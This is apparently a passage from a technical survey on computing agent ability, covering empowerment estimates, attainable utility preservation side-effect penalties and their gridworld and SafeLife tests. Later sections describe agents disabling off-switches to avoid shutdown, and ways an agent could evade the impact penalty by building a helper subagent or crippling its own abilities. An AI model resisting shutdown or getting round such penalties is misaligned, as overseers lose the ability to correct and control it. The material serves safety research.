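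A single game can also be undecidable if its allies see different things. Dima and Jamroga describe one in which two allies must act out a program's run while an opponent checks whether their accounts agree. The allies can keep going forever only if the program never halts. Vester proves a related result for three or more players with any finite amount of memory, but shows that the problem becomes decidable when their memory has a fixed bound. The problem is also decidable for a single agent in a single game, where the time limit makes no difference.

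These results show that no single method can settle every case, but it is still possible to settle some individual cases, as Dima and Jamroga do for Bob and his coffee.

### When a faster algorithm turns up

The gap in the satisfiability game depends on P and NP being different, which has not been proved. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that Anthropic proved an algebraic analogue in November 2026. The proof concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials, and it doesn't settle whether P and NP are different.

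A stronger assumption about SAT turned out to be false. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the version with three entries in each clause. It states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its algorithm runs in time

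(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where m is the number of clauses and O hides constant factors. The exponent on the 2 keeps growing with n, but eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation. An internal Claude model had found the core of it on 16 October without human input.

With the new algorithm, a program for the verifier can win every satisfiable game with three entries per clause in less than exponential time. The program sets the variables one at a time, and after each step uses the algorithm to check that the rest of the formula still has a solution. If the hypothesis had been true, no program could have won all these games that fast, by the same argument that Dima and Jamroga use for polynomial time.

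OpenAI's algorithm changes nothing for any game that someone could actually play. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is still an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method practical SAT solvers already use. The improvement also doesn't carry over to every problem in NP. For instance, it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

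Running-time classes describe how running time grows with the size of the game, so they give little information about a game of a particular size. Exhaustive search over 20 variables means trying about a million combinations, which a laptop can do in seconds, but over 200 variables it means trying about 10⁶⁰. The verifier's exponential-time program is the same in both cases but useful only in the smaller one.

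By Dima and Jamroga's definition, the verifier didn't gain any ability in October 2026, because the definition requires only that a suitable program exist. They point out that the agent need not be able to check that the program wins or runs in time. As in the lottery problem, the agent gets credit for the best option even if nobody has found it. To score what a verifier could have done in September 2026, one would have to count only the programs it already had or could have found in time.

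## Empowerment calculated from learned models and sampled actions

An agent's calculated empowerment can include control that the agent has no way to use. This resembles the problem of strategies nobody has found, even though the formula for empowerment contains no goal and therefore no best way to pursue one.

### A scrambled keyboard

Suppose an agent has a keyboard with 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Each key puts the world into a different one of 2¹²⁸ states, and the agent can see which state results. Someone paired the keys with the states at random and didn't tell the agent the pairing. Each key's outcome is certain, so empowerment is 128 bits. But if the agent tries to reach a particular state, it can only guess which key to press. Testing every key at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

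A panel of 128 labelled switches, each with its own light, also has 2¹²⁸ settings that lead to 2¹²⁸ different states, so its empowerment is 128 bits too. But with the panel, anyone can produce any pattern of lights they want. A machine built to help people by raising their empowerment would have no reason to give them the switches instead of the keyboard.

Empowerment can't distinguish the two devices because mutual information is symmetric. The 128 bits also measure how much an observer with the full list of pairings learns from the final state about which key the agent pressed. Engineers can give the receiver of a signal such a list, but an agent with a goal has to work out which key leads to the state it wants before it presses anything.

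The distribution of actions that attains the capacity doesn't help the agent either. For the keyboard, it means pressing every key with equal probability. This distribution is only used to score the state, and an agent seeking high empowerment would compare the scores of the states it could move to. Mohamed and Rezende use this kind of one-step comparison to choose their agents' actions in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015). They mention that an agent could also act on the capacity-attaining distribution, but its behaviour would vary a lot because that distribution spreads the agent evenly over everything it can reach.

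Calculating empowerment from what the agent knows can lower the keyboard's score. Salge and colleagues describe a "context-free" version, which averages each action's effects over all the states the world might be in. If the agent thinks every pairing of keys and effects is equally likely, every key has the same probabilities for what happens next, so the agent's context-free empowerment is 0 bits.

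This works only because the agent lacks a fact. Suppose instead that the pairing follows a published one-way function, so the agent can quickly calculate the state from a key, but not the key from a state. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) notes that modern cryptography assumes such functions exist. An agent that knows the function has a perfect model of the keyboard, so its empowerment is 128 bits again, although it still can't find the key for a state that someone else names. As with the safe whose code was far along in π, modelling the agent's uncertainty doesn't account for calculations the agent can't finish.

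### The cost of an exact answer

When actions have uncertain outcomes, the standard way to calculate empowerment is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence, calculate how much its distribution of outcomes differs from the average over all sequences.
3. Raise the probability of the sequences with distinctive outcomes and lower the rest.
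4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result stops changing.

With N actions there are N^K sequences of K steps. Mohamed and Rezende say the computation required is proportional to N^K × S², where S is the number of states. An agent with 12 actions has about 62 billion ten-step sequences and 15 quadrillion fifteen-step ones.

Even an exact calculation of empowerment can misstate what an agent can do, because it usually assumes that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) built a grid world in which a narrow corridor leads to an open square. On half of the square's tiles only left and right are safe, and on the other half only up and down. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that doesn't check its position soon loses track of which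 kind of tile it is on. The exact empowerment of fixed sequences is therefore low in the square and falls further as the sequences get longer, so an agent maximising it would stay in the corridor. An agent that checked its position before each move learned to travel safely around the square.

### Sampling, and a bridge that few sequences cross

Trying only some of the sequences and counting the different states they reach takes less computation. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) used this method for agents in a block world inspired by Minecraft. Before each move, the agent simulated 1,000 random fifteen-step sequences from each state it could move to. One trial of a sequence is enough in a world without chance, because the sequence will always lead to the same state.

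The method underestimates empowerment when random action sequences rarely reach some states. If a random sequence reaches a state with probability p, then at least one of m random sequences will reach it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. Suppose ten states are reachable. If each is equally likely, 100 sequences will almost certainly reach them all. If one has probability 0.91 and the other nine have probability 0.01 each, 100 sequences will reach 6.7 states on average. True empowerment is 3.3 bits in both cases, but the estimate in the second case is about 2.7 bits.

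*Impoverished empowerment*, which Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2011, selects sequences more carefully. Salge and colleagues explain that it examines all action sequences of a short length, keeps the few that contribute most to empowerment, and repeats the process from where those sequences end. For example, an agent with five actions has 625 four-step sequences. If it keeps ten of them and examines 625 more from each end point, it can plan eight steps ahead by examining 6,875 sequences instead of 390,625. One argument for the method is that it is closer to what a mind could plausibly do.

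Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues tested random sampling on a harder problem in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018). Their agent stood on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a narrow bridge to a much larger area. Crossing would greatly increase its empowerment, but the agent had to start with a specific series of four moves. If only one such series works, a random sequence has a 1 in 20,736 (12⁴) chance of starting with it. The agent could simulate at most 10,000 steps, enough for roughly 1,000 sequences, so its samples would usually include no crossings.

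Tree search spends the same budget less evenly. It builds a tree of possible futures and records which final states it has found through each branch. It then favours branches that have produced many different states per visit, with a small bonus for branches it has seldom tried. The study added three modifications:

- a preference for branches that lead to states their neighbours have not reached
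- credit for states the agent passes through, as well as the final one
- trying every possible action at the last step of each sequence

Over 100 runs, the agent made the right first move 2% of the time with random sampling, less than 5% with plain tree search, and 52% with all three modifications. Plain tree search did poorly because nothing directs it towards the bridge until some sequence crosses it. If only one of the agent's 12 actions led to the bridge, picking an action at random would have been right about 8% of the time. Random sampling may therefore have been worse than no calculation, possibly because the agent can find fewer places to go from a narrow bridge than from the platform.

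Sampling finds some crossings. In the 2014 experiments, nearly all agents facing a line of lava one block wide quickly put a block over it and crossed.

### Learning to work backwards from the result

Neural networks offer another approach. Mohamed and Rezende train a network, called a decoder, to look at the starting state s and the final state s′ and guess which action sequence a came between them. They then use

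Estimate(s) = H(A) + average of log₂ q(a | s, s′)

Here H(A) is the uncertainty about the sequence before anyone sees the result, and q is the probability the decoder assigns to the sequence the agent actually used. The estimate equals the mutual information if the decoder's probabilities are correct, and is lower otherwise. Training also adjusts the distribution of actions to maximize the estimate. The method learns from the agent's experience and doesn't need the transition probabilities.

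Mohamed and Rezende compared their network's estimates of empowerment with exact values in worlds of up to 400 states, using five-step action sequences. Although the network received only images as input, its estimates peaked in the same places as the exact values, and in a two-room world their correlation with the exact values was 1.00 after rounding.

The decoder must infer which key produced a given state, which the scrambled keyboard makes hard. If the agent presses all keys equally often and the decoder cannot narrow down the key at all, the estimate is 128 − 128 = 0 bits. If the decoder can always narrow the key down to 1,024 equally likely candidates, the estimate is 118 bits. This is 92% of the maximum, but an agent using the decoder to pick a key would reach its target state only one time in 1,024.

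*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* builds this kind of limit into the definition of information. Its measure, V-information, counts only what a chosen set V of predictors can extract. Unlike mutual information, it can be high in one direction and low in the other. With the one-way keyboard and a set of fast predictors, the key would give 128 bits about the state, but the state would give almost nothing about the key. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) likewise distinguishes preserving information from being able to discover and use it efficiently.

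Gregor and colleagues argue that an agent's empowerment should cover only the options it knows how to use, because an option doesn't help an agent that can't learn to use it. Their options are policies that react to what happens. In one experiment, a simulated agent learned 30 options, each ending in a different part of a grid, even though random pushes disturbed one step in five. With 30 options, the measured empowerment can be at most 4.9 bits, however many places the grid contains.

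A low estimate may also mean that training went badly. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) finds that one of Gregor and colleagues' two algorithms is biased in environments with randomness, which keeps it from reaching maximal empowerment. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) points out that the learned parts of such a system represent true empowerment only once they have converged, not during training.

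Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, sped up the calculation for continuous movements by assuming that outcomes follow a bell curve. Their simulated pendulum had the highest empowerment when balanced upright. They built the pendulum's physics into the program and left learned models for later work.

### Believed control and usable control

These methods can give three different figures for the same agent: the true capacity, the capacity in the agent's own model, and the control the agent can use. Wilson and colleagues had no operational definition of what an agent can actually do. When every action has one certain outcome, a simple substitute is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent could choose in advance and then reliably bring about.

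| Situation | True capacity (bits) | Capacity in the agent's model (bits) | Usable control (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 labelled switches | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Scrambled keyboard, no keys tried | 128 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrambled keyboard, 1,024 keys tried and remembered | 128 | About 10 | 10 |
| One-way keyboard, about a billion results calculated and stored | 128 | 128 | 30 |
| Eight dead buttons, each tried once | 0 | Up to 3 | 0 |

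In the last row, the model includes options the agent doesn't have. The buttons do nothing, but the agent's sensor fluctuates at random, so eight presses may give eight different readings. A model that attributes these differences to the buttons assigns each button its own outcome, which gives an empowerment of 3 bits. Salge and colleagues warn that sparse data can inflate estimated empowerment in this way, up to the logarithm of the number of actions.

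More data wouldn't correct every such mistake. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) describes a "schedule trap", in which an outside schedule determines what happens next, whatever the agent does. A model that treats the schedule as the agent's choice gives 1 bit of empowerment, when the correct figure is 0.

A learned model can also leave out options the agent has. Salge and colleagues note in their 2014 paper that a region the agent has barely explored can look the same in its model as one where outcomes are truly random. Both get low empowerment, so an agent that seeks empowerment will avoid both, even if a little more exploration would show that the barely explored one offers a lot of control.

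The same paper describes an agent with real options that it seldom used. The agent stood on top of a pile of blocks and could dig down but not climb back up, so digging would mean losing the positions above. It usually stayed on the surface, where there were only nine positions, yet its estimated empowerment included the places it could reach by digging. A variant called sustainable empowerment counts only states from which the agent could return.

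Control that an agent can actually use may still not help it reach its goals. With a billion stored results, the owner of the one-way keyboard can produce any state on that list, but a particular state it needs for some other reason is almost certainly not there. In *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) proves that an agent maximizing empowerment can choose to control a variable that is irrelevant to its task and has any number of settings, while learning nothing about the hidden fact that matters. The 128 lights could be such a variable.

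### When an approximation fits the agent

An example in Salge and colleagues' introduction to empowerment helps separate errors from real limits. An agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and a researcher rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5, a step left rounds to 1 and a step right rounds to 2, so the agent seems to have 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0, both steps round to 1, so it seems to have none. This difference is an error if the researcher rounded only for convenience, because the line is the same everywhere, but it is real if the agent's own sensor reports only whole numbers.

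The same question applies to sampling. The agent on the platform chose its moves using its own samples. When those samples missed the bridge, the low figure described what the agent could find, and the exact figure would have predicted its movements poorly. But if a researcher used the same 1,000 sequences to score a person who could see the bridge, the low figure would be wrong. If giving the researcher a faster computer would change the score while the agent stayed the same, the score partly measures the researcher's limits.

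For the scrambled keyboard, a sample can measure an agent's actual control better than the exact calculation does. The exact figure is 128 bits. A count based on 1,024 random presses gives 10 bits, which is what an agent could use if it had made those presses and remembered the results. The sample would overstate the control of an agent that forgot them.

Sampling also gives more weight to states that the agent can reach by many routes, while an exact count treats all reachable states the same. Salge and colleagues (2014) consider the extra weight an advantage, because the agent is less likely to lose access to these states if something blocks one route.

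### Empowerment on a budget

Tsiokos defines empowerment so that each action uses some of the agent's resources, and only sequences that fit within its starting budget count. Suppose an agent on a long line can step left, step right or wait. In five moves it can reach 11 positions, which gives 3.5 bits. If each step uses 1 unit, waiting uses none and the agent starts with 2 units, it can reach only five positions, which gives 2.3 bits. Tsiokos notes that checking only the starting budget can be too strict or too lenient when the agent gains resources along the way.

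In a separate experiment with free actions, Tsiokos varied the agent's skill by changing how often its moves went wrong. Median empowerment rose from 0.73 bits at the lowest skill level to 1.34 bits at the highest. Empowerment can therefore reflect how reliably an agent carries out its moves, as long as the transition probabilities include its errors. The budget does not include the effort of working out which action sequence to use.

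Changing a budget, such as a limit on motor power, can also change which state has more empowerment. Salge and colleagues calculated empowerment for a pendulum driven by a motor with limited average power. When the motor is weak, the pendulum has little empowerment hanging straight down, and a controller that always moves it towards higher empowerment swings it upright. With a strong enough motor, a new peak of empowerment appears around the hanging position, and the same controller can keep the pendulum there. They suggest that a strong agent can rest at the bottom because it can reach every relevant state from there, while a weak one has to position itself carefully. They also doubt that a limit on average power suits a real robot arm, which is more likely to have a fixed maximum acceleration.

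## Side-effect penalties calculated from learned value functions

Designers can also include a measure of ability in an agent's training reward. Turner and colleagues did this with attainable utility, the value an agent could obtain for a given goal, to limit the damage an agent does when its reward is wrong.

They treat reward design as a game with several rounds. The designers write a reward function, the agent follows the best policy it can find, the designers see what goes wrong and correct the reward, and the agent starts again. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment in the first round, the correction comes too late. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the corrected goal, even though nobody yet knows what it will be.

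Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals. The agent has to estimate from experience how well it would do at goals it has never pursued, and these estimates can be wrong.

### How the penalty works

1. The designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂, and so on. These can be random and need not include the correct goal.
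2. For each auxiliary reward, the agent learns an action-value function Qᵢ(s, a). This is the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the best policy for Rᵢ.
3. For each action it might take, the agent compares Qᵢ(s, a) with Qᵢ(s, ∅), where ∅ means doing nothing. It adds up the sizes of the differences.
4. It divides the sum by a scale, such as the total of the values for doing nothing.
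5. It multiplies the result by a constant λ and subtracts it from the task reward.

In symbols,

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose two auxiliary rewards have values of 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner would change them to 3 and 5. The absolute differences add up to 4 and the scale is 10, so with λ = 0.67 the agent's penalty for the push is about 0.27.

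The scale makes λ easier to interpret. Finishing the task ends the episode and drops every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty is exactly λ. An agent that earns 1 for finishing gets 1 − λ overall, and if λ is above 1 it never finishes.

The penalty counts increases as well as decreases because an agent that is about to be switched off can do more for almost any goal if it escapes. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage it from escaping.

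Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, called the stepwise inaction baseline, also avoids giving the agent a reason to undo its own work. The agent could have such a reason if the world were instead compared with how it would be had the agent never acted. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might take the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back to be smashed, because an intact vase would keep counting as a change.

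But comparing single steps can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. At γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the best policy for staying on would disable the switch at the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1, although an agent that kept doing nothing would be shut down and lose almost all of this reward. Turner and colleagues address this by simulating several steps of inaction after each option and comparing the values at the end, which requires a model of the environment.

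### Learning the values

In small worlds the agent can learn its auxiliary values by Q-learning. It keeps a table of estimates, and each time it takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, it makes this update for every auxiliary reward:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α × [ Rᵢ(s, a) + γ × max over a′ of Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Each experience updates the values for every goal, so the agent doesn't have to pursue the auxiliary goals to learn about them. But the update takes the maximum over the agent's current estimates, so a state's value can leave out a good route that the agent has never tried.

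The penalty shifts as these estimates change, which means that the agent is learning to maximize a moving target. Turner and colleagues prove that the target settles down. With probability 1, the penalty converges to the one calculated from exact values, and the agent's action-values for the penalized reward converge too. The proof needs these conditions:

- the numbers of states, actions and auxiliary rewards are finite, and γ is below 1
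- the agent goes on trying every action in every state forever, while increasingly favouring the best one
- the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares don't, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3, …
- the scale is always positive and also converges

The theorem gives no guarantee about the penalty after any particular amount of training. Even if every estimate is within 0.01 of the true value, the unscaled penalty can be off by as much as 0.6 with 30 auxiliary rewards, because each difference involves two estimates.

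Krakovna and colleagues use a related penalty called relative reachability. It is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline state:

RR(s; b) = average over states y of max( Reach(b; y) − Reach(s; y), 0 )

Here s is the agent's current state and b is the baseline. Suppose a room contains two vases, each intact or broken, which makes four states. While both are intact, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks one, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 1/2 at γ = 1.

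Krakovna and colleagues approximate reachability from the moves the agent has made. At the start, the program treats every state as unreachable from every other. When the agent moves from s to z, the program finds each state x that it knows can reach s and each state y that it knows can be reached from z, and updates the reachability of y from x to reflect the route through the new move. This assumes that each action always has the same result. If that holds, the estimates are never too high, because they rely only on moves the agent has made, but they stay at zero for any state it hasn't found a way to reach.

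The method also stores a number for every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 in five small grids, each designed to tempt the agent into one mistake:

- pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck
- bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth
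- disabling an off-switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- blocking a pallet that is on its way to a person

The agent earned 1 for its task and lost 2 for the mistake, but it never observed the loss. In each trial, it had 30 auxiliary reward functions that gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. It trained for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, acting at random in the first 4,000.

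| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, learned values and one-step comparison | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, learned values and a perfect model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Same, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
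| Same, penalizing only decreases | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The agent that passed every test planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. Without the model, AUP left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, which also stopped it from finishing any task. So these experiments show that learned auxiliary values can be good enough in a tiny world, but not that an agent can learn everything the penalty needs.

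Random auxiliary rewards worked surprisingly well, and five were enough in the crate world. Turner and colleagues argue that if values for different goals were unrelated, the designers would need an enormous number of random rewards before one happened to discourage side effects.

The table isn't a fair comparison of attainable utility and reachability, because the reachability agent used a different baseline and penalized only decreases. Turner and colleagues expect that the reachability agent would pass all five tests with their design choices. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures with three baselines in their own gridworlds and found that both performed well with the stepwise baseline. With the starting state as the baseline, both led the agent to take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.

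### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces SafeLife, a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid and earns rewards for tasks such as creating patterns, but it can wreck other patterns just by walking past them. Agents trained on the reward alone did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

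A SafeLife world has billions of states, too many for a table, so Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used neural networks and a single auxiliary reward in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Their agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and they trained a network to compress each view of the world into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. They trained a second network for a million steps to estimate action-values for that reward. They then froze the second network and trained the agent on its task for 3.9 million steps, raising λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

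They compared AUP with PPO, a standard training algorithm with no side-effect penalty. They measured side effects by how far the fragile green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
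| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

The figures depend a lot on which worlds the agent encountered. When Turner and colleagues repeated the easy task on other randomly generated sets of worlds, the same settings gave 98% of PPO's reward and just over half its side effects. They also tested the agents in their training worlds, except in a variant where every episode took place in a new world.

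A cruder penalty, on every cell that differed from its starting state, protected the green cells better than AUP when the task was to remove red cells and in the pattern task with more green cells, but the agent earned less reward in both. When new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward under this penalty. The cruder penalty treats every change alike, while AUP only slightly penalizes changes the agent can easily undo, such as moving a crate that it could move back.

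Two results are hard to explain if the learned values are close to exact. In the gridworlds, the agent caused fewer side effects with more auxiliary rewards, but in SafeLife it did poorly with more than two. Compressing each view into more than one number also tended to increase side effects. Turner and colleagues found that rewards based on these longer summaries were harder to learn, so the action-values were presumably less accurate.

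The penalty also raised the agent's reward on two tasks. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of optimal policies but not necessarily of learned ones. A penalty can help an imperfect learner get closer to the best possible score on the original task, though it can't raise that score.

They describe their network as a stand-in for the optimal action-values, but they trained it by adapting the part of PPO that estimates the value of the current policy. Its estimates may therefore have been closer to what the agent had learned to achieve on the auxiliary goal than to the best achievable.

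### Later work on the penalty

Both sets of experiments are early, and later researchers have found problems that better estimates would not fix. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. A car on a motorway will probably crash if its controller does nothing, so inaction is a poor standard for judging its other actions. They also describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste, and so would choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen.

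Choosing λ is also difficult. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues respond that the useful range may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

By 2021 Turner was less hopeful about using such penalties to control advanced AI. On the AXRP podcast, he said that even if designers could reliably limit a system's impact, competition would push companies to set the limit too high. He still thought the penalties could help keep ordinary robots from breaking things.

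Other researchers have changed what goes into the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps estimated action-values and the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative changes. This leaves the agent free to improve its abilities, but in the gridworlds, penalizing only negative changes also led AUP to disable its off-switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) deals with agents that can't observe the whole state, and averages each auxiliary score over the agent's beliefs about that state. If the agent doesn't know that an action will break something, the breakage won't change its beliefs or the penalty.

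Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, go further and drop the requirement for action-values. They list three limitations of the original method: it needs optimal action-values, it has no principled way to set λ, and it offers no guarantee about how often things go wrong. Their penalty has the same form,

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

but each qᵢ can be any numerical score, such as a smaller language model's rating of the action, and a₀ is a cautious default action. They also adjust λ after every step:

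λ(next) = λ + η × (loss − target)

The loss is between 0 and 1 and measures how badly the step went, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 0.05 and η = 0.1, a step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005. One such failure therefore raises λ by as much as 19 harmless steps lower it, which keeps the long-run failure rate near one in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to the target or below if a high enough λ makes the agent safe.

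This avoids having to estimate what the agent could achieve, but the penalty then measures changes in ability only if the scores do. If none of the scores reflect a certain kind of damage, the penalty won't either. Raising λ helps only if someone notices the loss afterwards, and even then only by making the agent more cautious in general.

### A locked door and a new skill

A robot in a building has one auxiliary goal, to reach a storeroom. The best policy has a value of 0.9 when the door is unlocked, but only 0.1 when it is locked, because the robot then has to take a long way round. This example omits the scale and λ for simplicity.

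Locking the door changes the exact value by 0.8, so the penalty is 0.8. But if the robot never learned to turn a door handle, it knows only the long way round and estimates the value at 0.1 whether or not it locks the door. The penalty calculated from these estimates is zero, so the robot may lock the door for even a slight advantage in its task.

The convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees that the estimate will reach 0.9 only if the robot keeps trying every action in every state, including turning the handle. Designers can make this possible in training by unlocking the door at the start of each episode, but in a real building the robot may lock it for good before it learns what the door is for.

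Now suppose the door stays unlocked and the robot spends a step practising with the handle. Afterwards it estimates the storeroom's value at 0.9, whereas without the practice it would still estimate 0.1. If the penalty compares these two estimates, it is 0.8 even though the building hasn't changed. With exact values the penalty would be zero, since the best policy could open the door all along.

| Action | Exact values with and without it | Penalty | Learned values with and without it | Penalty |
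|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locking the door | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0 |
| Practising with the handle | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 |

Some learned penalties do not penalize practice. In the gridworld algorithm, both values come from the same table at the same moment, so practice that raises them equally adds no penalty. Practice can still change the penalties for other actions. Once the robot can open doors, the penalty for locking one is 0.8 instead of 0. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues froze the auxiliary network before they applied the penalty, so nothing the agent learned later could affect its auxiliary values. Freezing removes the penalty for practice, but it also preserves any gaps in what the network had learned about doors.

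Random errors in the learned values also make inaction look better than it is. Suppose an action makes no difference to any auxiliary goal, but each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates for acting and for doing nothing then differ by about 0.11 on average. Averaging over more auxiliary goals doesn't help, because the penalty uses the size of each difference, so positive and negative errors can't cancel. The penalty for doing nothing is always exactly zero, since the agent compares that estimate with itself.

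### Building another agent

Stuart Armstrong raised an objection that applies even if the values are exact. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot on a grid earns its task reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary reward is for any robot reaching a red button, which is eight moves away. With γ = 0.9, the robot's attainable value for the red button is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The parts of a second robot lie beside the first.

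The first robot assembles the second and programs it to wait for two turns and then pursue the first robot's goal. None of this changes how quickly the first robot could walk to the red button, so the stepwise penalty stays at zero. The first robot then does nothing forever, which also incurs no penalty, and the penalty doesn't restrict what the second robot does.

Comparing the world with one in which the first robot never acted puts some limits on the second robot. In Armstrong's example, the short path to the blue button passes close to the red one. If the first robot took this path, its attainable value for the red button would rise, so it has to take a 28-move detour to avoid any penalty. A second robot can take the short path in nine moves without changing the first robot's attainable value, because the first robot is still eight moves from the red button and can't give the second robot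 orders. At γ = 0.9, the blue button is worth about 0.39 by the short path and 0.05 by the detour, before counting the time it takes to build the second robot.

The second robot still causes a penalty if it steps on the red button. But the rule was meant to limit what the first robot is able to do, and it now limits only what the second robot actually does, which is a much weaker restriction.

The first robot doesn't need a second one. It could disable its own ability to turn corners and then walk straight past the red button without penalty, because it could never reach the button. Armstrong concludes that any penalty based on an agent's possible future actions gives the agent a reason to restrict those actions. The trick makes the agent stronger than the penalty is meant to allow, but not weaker, so Armstrong thinks it undermines AUP more than relative reachability, which is mainly meant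 to preserve abilities.

Armstrong supports this with worked examples rather than experiments, and it requires an agent that can design a helper with very precise behaviour. With many auxiliary goals, the helper would have to leave the agent's ability to achieve each one nearly unchanged. Armstrong expects an intelligent agent to manage this, since the helper only has to lower the total penalty.

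Learned values could make the trick easier. With exact values, the first robot has to give up control of its helper, because an obedient helper near the red button would raise its attainable value. A robot that has never had a helper may not have learned what it could achieve by giving orders, so it could keep full control of the helper without its estimates rising.

### Penalizing what the agent itself would do

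AUP measures how well a perfect maximizer would pursue each auxiliary goal if it took over after the agent's next action. A reader commenting on TurnTrout's 2020 talk suggests measuring instead how well the agent itself expects it would do if given that goal. In terms of the goal-to-policy function, pol(Rᵢ) replaces the best policy for each auxiliary reward Rᵢ.

The commenter's example is a button that makes whoever presses it omnipotent. Suppose the button is ten steps away, pressing it is worth 1 for every auxiliary goal, and γ = 0.996. A perfect maximizer would walk to the button from anywhere nearby, so the value is 0.965 if the agent takes a step towards the button and 0.961 if it stands still. The penalty for the step is the difference, 0.004, and the penalties for all ten steps add up to about 0.04. But suppose the agent expects to continue to the button if it takes the first step,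 and to stay where it is otherwise. The values are then 0.965 and 0, so the penalty for the first step alone is 0.965.

The commenter also saw a way around this. If the first step towards the button is also the first step towards the agent's ordinary task, the agent may expect the penalty to stop it before it gets to the button, so the step looks harmless.

This prediction is circular. If the agent expects the penalty to keep it from the button, its expected power is low, so the penalty is low and may not keep it from the button. One solution is to define pol as what the agent would do for each goal if there were no penalty. The agent can work this out first and then calculate the penalty from it. This also removes the excuse about the ordinary task, because the agent no longer gets credit for restraint it expects the penalty to impose.

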